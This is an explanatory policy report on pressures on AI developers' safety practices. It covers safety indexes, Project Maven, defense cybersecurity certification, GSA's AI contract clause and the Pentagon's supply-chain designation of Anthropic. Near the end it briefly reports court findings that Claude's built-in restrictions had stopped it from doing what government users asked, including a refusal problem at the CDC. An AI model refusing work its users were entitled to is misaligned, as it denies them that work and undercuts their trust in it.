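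The business group has only four companies, with scores ranging from 39 to 95, so a few missing vendors could make a large difference to its average. If four more business vendors had been in the index and had each scored 25, the average for companies that did not write their own reports, the group's average would be 46.5 instead of 68. That is still well above the other nine companies' average of 29, but the gap would be less than half as large.

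Disclosure is also different from safety. A company could earn points in the index for stating how much water it used to train its model, or who supplied its computers. Writer came second overall but earned only 40% of the points for risks and 40% of those for measures to reduce them. OpenAI scored less than half as much as Writer overall but earned 60% and 80%. Only two business vendors, AI21 Labs and IBM, and two of the most famous AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release.

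### Which companies get a safety grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to a measure of safety. Its publisher, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The indicators cover topics such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling more powerful AI. Companies could supplement the public evidence by answering a survey.

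Anthropic received the highest grade in the July 2026 edition, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency, out of 100 (Wan and colleagues) | Safety grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 35 | C |
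| Anthropic | 80.0% | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 41 | C |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 39 | not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 31 | D+ |
| IBM | 53.3% | 95 | not graded |
| Palantir | 46.7% | not scored | not graded |
| Cohere | 43.3% | declined | not graded |
| Scale AI | 40.0% | not scored | not graded |
| Writer | did not sign | 72 | not graded |
| Mistral | did not sign | 18 | F |
| xAI | did not sign | 14 | F |

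Of the six companies in both older studies, IBM had the lowest White House score and the highest transparency score. Part of the reason is that Wang and colleagues searched for evidence, while the transparency index team asked companies for it. IBM had used staff volunteers and an outside firm to red-team its model, but had published too little about this to earn any red-teaming points from Wang and colleagues. For the transparency index, it answered the researchers' questions one by one, mostly following the format of their examples. Other companies also disclosed more when asked. Eight of the 13 developers in the index described how they protect their model weights, some for the first time. Business vendors may sometimes leave their practices undisclosed only because nobody has asked about them.

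xAI came near the bottom even though its well-known owner and consumer chatbot give journalists every reason to write about it. Its transparency was poor, and its safety grade fell from a D in December 2025 to an F. Like Anduril, xAI may have enough support from its customers and investors that criticism does it little harm.

Grades did not generally improve under pressure either. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute had also graded in December, only Meta got a higher grade in July, while three got the same grade and four got lower ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. These are among the most closely watched AI companies, and a unilateral pause is probably the most demanding promise they had made. Most of them did publish fuller safety frameworks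 over the period, but this may have been because legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching.

Small changes in these grades mean little, because each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence. The choice of companies matters more here. The index leaves out Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Writer, which all sell AI to businesses. It also leaves out Palantir, Scale AI and BigBear.ai, along with low-profile developers such as Arcee. A journalist who uses the index to find the worst safety record in AI will see xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral at the bottom, but can't tell from it whether an omitted military contractor might be worse.

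This choice is practical, since experts can study only so many companies and the developers of the most powerful models may pose the greatest risks. The list can also grow, as it did when Mistral, ungraded in the previous edition, was added to this one and came last. Although that is only one case, it gives some reason to doubt that ungraded companies are safer than graded ones.

### Pressure from employees

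Employees can put pressure on a company even if journalists never write about it. They see what the company does and know who is responsible, so in the formula for *R*, the chance of observing conduct (*o*) and the chance of tracing it (*t*) are both close to 1. *R* then depends mainly on whether the employees object (*j*) and how much the company would lose if they left or refused to work (*L*).

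The best-known example is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage with machine learning. In April 2018, after Google's role became widely known inside the company, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. About a dozen resigned. On June 1, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within a week it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

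Google gave up little immediate revenue. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, took in $136.8 billion that year. If replacing a scarce AI engineer cost $1 million (an invented figure), a dozen resignations would cost $12 million, more than the contract. But Google had hoped the work would grow, to as much as $250 million a year according to leaked internal emails, so its managers were probably also worried about losing many more people than the dozen who had already left.

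The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies. Palantir took over work that Google had given up, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million over five years for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project. As with cluster shells, the customer found a supplier less exposed to the pressure. At $1 million per resignation, Palantir would have to lose 96 engineers a year before the cost matched the average annual revenue from the full contract. It is also less likely to lose them over military work, because people who join Palantir know that it sells to armed forces.

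In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after making it. In a post about the change, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

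According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also went back on earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which brought it into conflict with the Pentagon. Once most large developers accept military work, an engineer who objects to it has fewer other places to work, so a threat to resign becomes less convincing.

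Employees would not need to threaten resignation if they had the authority to stop a release. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that only two of the 16 White House signatories, Google and Inflection, had given real authority to their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Companies can also make speaking out risky. The Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from disparaging the company, even though Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable.

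Defense contractors' employees face a stronger barrier. Staff with security clearances, like most of BigBear.ai's, could commit a crime by telling a reporter about a classified system they thought was unsafe. They can complain to managers or official watchdogs, but they cannot easily campaign openly, as Google's employees did.

At a low-profile developer, by contrast, a few employees could have a great deal of power. If five researchers had walked out of Arcee while it was training Trinity, the company would have lost a sixth of its staff and possibly the model. Their threat to leave would not have needed press coverage to work. But they would have had to disagree with the founders to make it, and founders of small companies usually hire people who share their aims.

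## Government purchasing: how a contract clause changes a supplier

A government that buys from a developer can write its demand into the contract and buy from another supplier if the developer refuses. In the decision rule, this pressure works through *S*, the profit that depends on buyers who require a practice. It does not require press coverage or objections from the public or the developer's staff, so it can influence a defense contractor or an obscure vendor that public criticism does not affect.

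A clause changes a supplier's conduct in several steps, any of which can fail. Officials write a requirement, such as encrypting sensitive files or testing a model before delivery. They make it a condition of bidding, so a company that won't comply can't win the work. The bidder then has to prove that it complies, either by attestation (its own signed statement) or by certification (an outside assessor's confirmation that it meets a standard). A flow-down clause obliges the winning company to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers, some of which may never deal with the government. If a supplier has not complied, the government can terminate the contract, or sue for fraud if the supplier knowingly lied to get paid.

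Among fields close to AI, cybersecurity has the longest record of this sequence. For years the Pentagon made bidders accept its demanding requirements but took their word that they had complied.

### Defense suppliers that graded themselves

Many Pentagon suppliers handle information that is sensitive but not classified, such as drawings of weapon parts. A standard contract clause gave them until the end of 2017 to put in place 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Suppliers also had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handled the same information. A company promised to meet the requirements by submitting a bid.

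In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently following security rules. Auditors found that some companies did not use multifactor authentication or enforce strong passwords, and that some had not fixed known weaknesses in their networks. Pentagon contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before awarding it a contract.

The Pentagon responded in November 2020 by asking suppliers to score themselves against the 110 requirements and enter the result in a government database. A company lost one, three or five points for most of the requirements it had not met, so scores could range from −203 to a perfect 110. Contracting officers could now see which companies admitted to poor security, but they still relied on the companies' own assessments.

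MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. The company did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

### Fraud claims as enforcement

The government pursued MORSECORP under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against cheating the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by choosing not to check. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In October 2021 the Justice Department announced it would use the law against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

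| Company or university | Settlement | Amount | What the government or a whistleblower alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its security to win contracts |
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Failed to put required controls in place on defense and NASA contracts |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Left a false score uncorrected and lacked required controls |
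| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a noncompliant internal system for work on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Reported a score for a computing environment that did not really exist |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | $421,234 | Failed to protect drawings of parts it made for defense contractors |

These six settlements total about $24.5 million, which is small compared with the more than $400 billion a year that the Pentagon spends on contracts. Most resolved allegations without any finding of liability. But the cases show that the law can be enforced against companies of very different sizes, including those further down the supply chain, such as Swiss Automation, a machining firm in Illinois. The government did not have to prove that hackers had stolen anything, because the alleged wrong was taking payment while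 failing to provide the promised security.

Insiders started at least five of the six cases. Brian Markus, Aerojet Rocketdyne's former head of cybersecurity, received $2.61 million. The law offers a defense contractor's employees a financial reward for reporting a broken promise and lets them report it under court seal instead of through the press, neither of which Google's protesters had. Employees can use the law only if the company has made a promise specific enough to break, so the wording of a clause matters a great deal.

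Even so, lying can be profitable if few insiders come forward. Suppose a contractor saves $300,000 a year (an invented figure) by skipping controls for five years, or $1.5 million in all. If exposure would cost it $4.6 million, as it cost MORSECORP, lying loses money on average only if the chance of exposure is above about one in three. Legal fees and lost contracts would lower that threshold, but a small firm with a few loyal employees might still take the risk.

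### Sending in assessors

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), first published in January 2020 and simplified in 2021. Level 1 covers basic contract information and still relies on a yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers more sensitive information and uses the same 110 requirements as before, but most companies need an accredited outside assessor to check them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive programs, and government staff assess compliance. At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies, and a knowingly false affirmation can lead to a False Claims Act case.

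CMMC became a contract condition on November 10, 2025, and the rule introduces it in four phases. In the first, contracts mostly call for self-assessments. The second, which requires outside certification at Level 2, was scheduled to start on November 10, 2026. Level 3 follows a year later. In November 2028, almost eleven years after the deadline for the original controls, the requirement extends to all contracts that involve the protected information, except purchases of only off-the-shelf commercial products.

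Outside assessment is expensive for a small company. The Pentagon estimated that a Level 2 certification and the accompanying affirmations would cost a small company $104,670 over three years and a larger one $117,768. These figures exclude the cost of the controls themselves, on the grounds that suppliers should already have had them.

The assessment costs the larger company about $39,000 a year, which is trivial for a contractor the size of BigBear.ai, and the small company about $35,000. If the small company earns a 5% profit on defense work (an invented but plausible margin), it needs roughly $700,000 of that work a year to cover the assessment. A machine shop that sells $300,000 worth of brackets a year to the Pentagon's contractors would do better to stop selling to them. That may be the right result if the shop could not protect the drawings, but the cost would also drive out a careful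 shop of the same size.

Assessment capacity may also limit the program. The Pentagon expected more than 76,000 companies to need outside certification at Level 2, but only a few hundred had it when the first phase began. Since certificates last three years, a fully working program would need around 25,000 assessments a year. The rules let a company win a contract with a score of 88 out of 110 if the missing items are not critical and it fixes them within 180 days. Officials can also postpone the certification requirement until they extend a contract. Both allowances keep suppliers in business but weaken security somewhat, and a government that badly needs a product will be tempted to use them.

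### The British certificate and its insurance claims

The United Kingdom chose a much smaller set of demands. Cyber Essentials, which began in 2014, requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. A company answers a questionnaire, and a certification body checks the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on technical tests. The basic certificate costs a very small business a little over £300 a year. Since October 2014, central government has required certification for some contracts, mainly those where suppliers handle personal information or provide certain IT services.

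The controls seem to work against ordinary attacks. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such and colleagues used networks modeled on real small businesses to examine 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The five controls stopped or reduced nearly all of them. In an evaluation the British government published in 2024, about four in five certified organizations were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, though these organizations had paid for certification and were not neutral judges of it.

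According to the government, organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than organizations without them. This does not prove that certification prevented those claims, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate and to pass.

Certified companies could make far fewer claims than others even if certification changed nobody's behavior. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 10% chance. If 95% of certified companies are careful, 1.45% of them will claim in a year. If only 30% of uncertified companies are careful, 7.3% of them will claim. The claim rate would then be 80% lower among certified companies. Differences in company size, industry and insurance cover could widen or narrow the gap.

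The government's own purchasing rule allows a better test. In 2014, some suppliers had to get certified to keep their contracts, whether or not they were careful, while similar suppliers in other lines of work did not. Comparing how the two groups' breach rates changed after the rule took effect would give a much better estimate of what the requirement achieved. The laboratory results make some benefit likely, but 92% is probably too high.

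Cyber Essentials also shows that a purchasing requirement can fail to spread far by itself. In the government's 2024 survey of cyber breaches, ten years after the scheme began, only about 3% of British businesses reported following it. Most companies whose customers did not ask for it did not adopt it, despite its low price.

### From memos to a clause for AI

American officials began to write AI into purchasing rules in 2024. That autumn the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-24-18, telling agencies how to manage risks to people's rights and safety when buying AI. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which gives more weight to competition, American-made AI and avoiding dependence on a single vendor. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its likely effects before using it. In July 2025 an executive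 order told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Memos bind only agencies, so the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the federal government can use, drafted clause 552.239-7001 to reach suppliers. It released a version in March 2026, shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic.

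GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system also could not have refused a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", although the developer would not have had to retrain its model. A developer's own rule against helping with mass surveillance could be such a policy, and for a practice like that, the clause would have made *S* negative.

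The March draft would have overridden some safety norms, but other terms in it would have strengthened others. Contractors would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours, keep the evidence for at least 90 days, and tell the government when a change to a model weakened its guardrails. The government could have run its own safety tests on the system. The draft would also have banned AI with any foreign components and stopped contractors from training language models on government data. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* points out that the training restriction is consistent with M-25-22.

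GSA published a revised draft on June 17. It dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" license and gave contractors the right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the new license covered only the contract's own purposes and scope. The draft also replaced the ban on foreign models with a duty to make the most of American ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The March version covered GSA's main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, but the June version would have applied to all contracts that GSA administers, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*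 notes.

Suppliers then argued about who should be responsible for a model. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for systems it did not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, by contrast, warned that the flow-down terms would fall on publishers of open models that had no dealings with the government and never saw its data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). These publishers could not comply, it said, so agencies would lose access to their models. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called the flow-down duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

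Although both companies had a commercial interest in the answer, the difficulty is real. A defense supplier can install multifactor authentication in its own office, but an integrator that rents a model from someone else cannot retrain it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, argued in its Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001 (2026) that contractors can answer only for what they control. If no party to the contract controls the model's behavior, no party can ensure that it meets a requirement.

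### The terms in force since October 2026

GSA's final AI contract clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, ties a contractor's duties to data. It applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A contractor that uses AI only inside its own business is generally exempt. The clause covers document and productivity tools with AI features, some of which the June draft had excluded.

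The table lists the main requirements described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Wiley, Will, 2026) and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). It also includes a judgment of whom each requirement mainly protects.

| Subject | What the contractor must do | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Let hosting, support and similar providers see government data only as far as the contract requires | Buyer |
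| Data deletion | Permanently delete government data and custom work at the end, including copies, backups and the weights of models fine-tuned for the government, unless told otherwise | Buyer |
| New versions | Make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor ones) | Buyer |
| Harmful changes | Report within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes outputs less truthful | Buyer and public |
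| Testing | Make best efforts to provide tools that let the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it | Buyer and public |
| Agents' actions | Provide a summary of the steps, data sources and choices of model that the system records | Buyer and public |
| Accuracy | Make reasonable efforts to build a model that answers factually and admits uncertainty | Buyer and public |
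| Subcontractors | Make best efforts to vet them, pass on the clause if they handle government data, and collect attestations | Depends on the terms passed on |
| Violations | Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Buyer and public |

The terms that protect only the buyer are usually the firmest, such as a requirement to delete files, which a contractor either meets or doesn't. The duties that could also help the public tend to require "reasonable" or "best" efforts, and a whistleblower would find it much harder to prove that a company had not made a reasonable effort than that it lacked multifactor authentication. A knowingly false attestation about an AI model could probably support a False Claims Act case, but the lawyers would need something as definite as the score of 104 that MORSECORP reported.

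Government testing is the most promising of these terms because it does not depend on the supplier's honesty. Officials can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors", and can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft let them keep their tests secret unless they took action against a contractor (Parker Poe, 2026), which would make it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass. But the right to test is useless until an agency has the staff and the tests to use it. In cybersecurity, for example, the inspector general found contracting offices that had required good security for years without checking for it.

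The notice of harmful changes is also useful, but it comes late. Zava observes that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so an agency may have been using a weakened model for some time before it is notified. A contractor that does not look for such changes may never identify one. If an outside developer withdraws a model, the contractor only has to report this within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available.

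The largest benefit to the public would be indirect. If a developer serves the same model to an agency and to everyone else, any guardrail it keeps for the agency also protects its other users. But the developer can build a separate version for the government, and it has more reason to do so the more the agency's demands differ from other customers' demands.

The clause's first public draft, from March, left out some of the best-known AI safety norms. It had no requirement to test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or to publish a safety policy. The government asked for existing documentation and could keep what it received confidential. Like Cohere's business customers, it wrote the contract mainly to address ways AI could harm the buyer.

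The penalties are also modest. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the affected order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Losing the order and future ones would usually hurt the contractor more, so *S* remains the main source of pressure.

### Developers beyond the clause

Under the final text, as Wiley summarizes it, a company counts as a subcontractor only if it supplies something in connection with the contract and handles government data. Suppose an integrator downloads Arcee's Trinity and runs it on its own servers for a federal agency. Arcee never receives the agency's data, so under this definition the clause gives Arcee no duties, even though only Arcee knows how it trained the model. The integrator can test the model and add filters, but it cannot make Arcee do anything.

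Making obligations "follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Nvidia had asked, is a sensible way to protect data but a poor way to influence developers. It spares open-weight developers duties they could not perform, but it also lets low-profile developers, which public pressure already misses, escape the purchasing channel. The requirements on foreign control are an exception. Contractors need not pass them down for models whose code and training data are published along with their weights, but Will reports that models with only published weights do not get the same relief.

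Other developers can avoid the clause by selling only to private customers, such as banks or hobbyists. Some suppliers also warned GSA that they might sell to the government through other agencies' contracts instead. BigBear.ai and Anduril get much of their work from the armed forces, which do much of their own buying, and GSA's terms would not automatically apply to those purchases. A contractor could therefore face strict AI terms when it sells a chatbot to a civilian agency and different ones when it sells targeting software to the Army.

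Small developers might give up federal work even if they want it. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) told GSA that the June draft would put a disproportionate burden on small and very small businesses, and PSC raised a similar concern about uneven compliance costs. Trade associations usually say this about new rules, and GSA did cut back the duties afterward. But as with CMMC, the cost of records, vetting and testing tools does not shrink in proportion to the contract, so a company with one small federal customer has the strongest reason to leave rather than comply. If it leaves, the government buys from larger firms and the company's practices do not change.

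A purchasing rule's requirements can also change with the people in office. M-24-18 lasted about six months before a new administration replaced it. The 2025 executive order introduced the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which dominated the debate on GSA's first two public drafts but is mostly absent from the final text. Contractors must still supply related documentation on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, thought the final version left less room for political misuse than the earlier ones but that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

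GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that it can use immediately and withdraw without asking Congress. It plans a formal rulemaking later. A developer deciding whether to spend $2 million on a testing program therefore has to guess how long the government will require it. If the developer expects the next administration to drop the requirement, it may do only the minimum needed to comply now.

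Some purchasing rules survive changes of government. The Pentagon published CMMC under the first Trump administration, rewrote it under Biden and began enforcing it under the second Trump administration. Britain's Cyber Essentials has outlasted several prime ministers. Both schemes protect the government's own information, which every administration wants to keep secure. A requirement that mainly protects the public may not keep the support of the next government.

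## Defense contractors and a customer that rejects the norm

A defense contractor's largest customer can influence the contractor's conduct more than any critic can, and can push it toward a safety norm or away from one. The Pentagon got suppliers to pay for outside cybersecurity assessments by making certification a condition of bidding. But CAPCO, one of the landmine companies, refused to renounce mines because it intended to supply whatever the government thought necessary.

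The decision rule suggests that pushing a contractor away from a norm is easier than pushing it toward one. Suppose one ministry supplies $27 million of a contractor's $30 million yearly profit (the figures are invented). If the ministry wants a testing program that costs $2 million a year, the contractor adopts it once it sees more than about a 7% chance of losing the account by refusing. If the ministry instead wants the contractor to drop a practice whose only benefit to the company is avoiding $6,000 a year in reputational loss, the contractor drops it once that chance exceeds one in 4,500, even if doing so saves no money.

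### The Pentagon's own rules for AI

The Pentagon has safety norms of its own. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Some systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks are exempt from review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

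The directive also calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, and for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Federal law separately requires operational testing of major weapons before full production. These requirements depend on people to carry them out, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous staff.

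In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. The principles and the directive mainly bind officials. They affect a contractor when those officials turn them into specifications and tests that a product has to pass.

Hegseth changed the emphasis with an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026. In a subsection on "responsible AI", he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". According to the Institute for Law & AI, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all the Pentagon's AI contracts. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

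The memo left Directive 3000.09 in place and did not formally withdraw the five principles, but both are internal policies that the Pentagon can rewrite. Congress requires the secretary to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but he does not need its permission to make them. A contractor that relies on these rules instead of setting its own limits is therefore relying on its customer not to change them.

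### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic also set limits on military use of its Claude models, which American defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

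In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Unlike Google, which had withdrawn from Project Maven, Anthropic wanted to keep its military work and limit how the military used its product.

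Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense, to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

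President Trump responded the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice that it had been designated a supply chain risk. That same morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

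Hegseth's announcement threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the Pentagon's own contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value. A buyer that can make its other suppliers join a boycott can therefore threaten a company with losses much larger than the buyer's own spending.

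### The case for each side

The Pentagon's case starts with who should make military decisions. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that Amodei, unlike the president and Congress, was not elected by anyone. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use, an executive who is not accountable to the public has a say in how the country defends itself.

Michael also wrote that a question from an Anthropic executive made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. The executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked the question to Palantir and the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. A commander under attack would not want to wait for Anthropic's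 answer.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

In its public statement, Anthropic argued that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company objected that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible, so a use could be legal and still threaten Americans' liberties.

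Anthropic also responded to the fear of sabotage. Its two limits existed only in contracts. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Officials and cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation the executive had asked about, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

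This technical evidence is a good response to the fear of a sudden shutdown, but it does not settle who should decide which uses are acceptable. The Pentagon could reply that testing under Directive 3000.09 would keep an unreliable model out of a weapon. Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon can waive the directive's reviews or change its terms. The argument about elected authority mainly supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else. It gives much less support for barring an airline that also sells to the military from using Claude for customer service.

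### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws with similar purposes but different wording. Challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | 2018 law |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
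| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review these exclusions |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Lin had already blocked the measures challenged in her court with a preliminary injunction in March. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond before acting, and exceeded its authority under Section 3252. She read that law as aimed at covert attacks, not at a company that openly insists on a contract term. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

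Lin also found serious faults in how the Pentagon reached its decision. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. He finished the four-page memo after Hegseth had announced the result. Nothing in the record discussed less drastic options. The government's lawyers no longer relied on Michael's warning that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version of Claude. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it could choose any AI supplier.

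Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they were concerned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) adds that the court pointed to earlier cases in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known refusal problem, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had caused it maliciously.

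The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to break completely with Anthropic rather than investigate every contractor's use of Claude. It ruled that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the company had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation.

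Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not write the law to apply to a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

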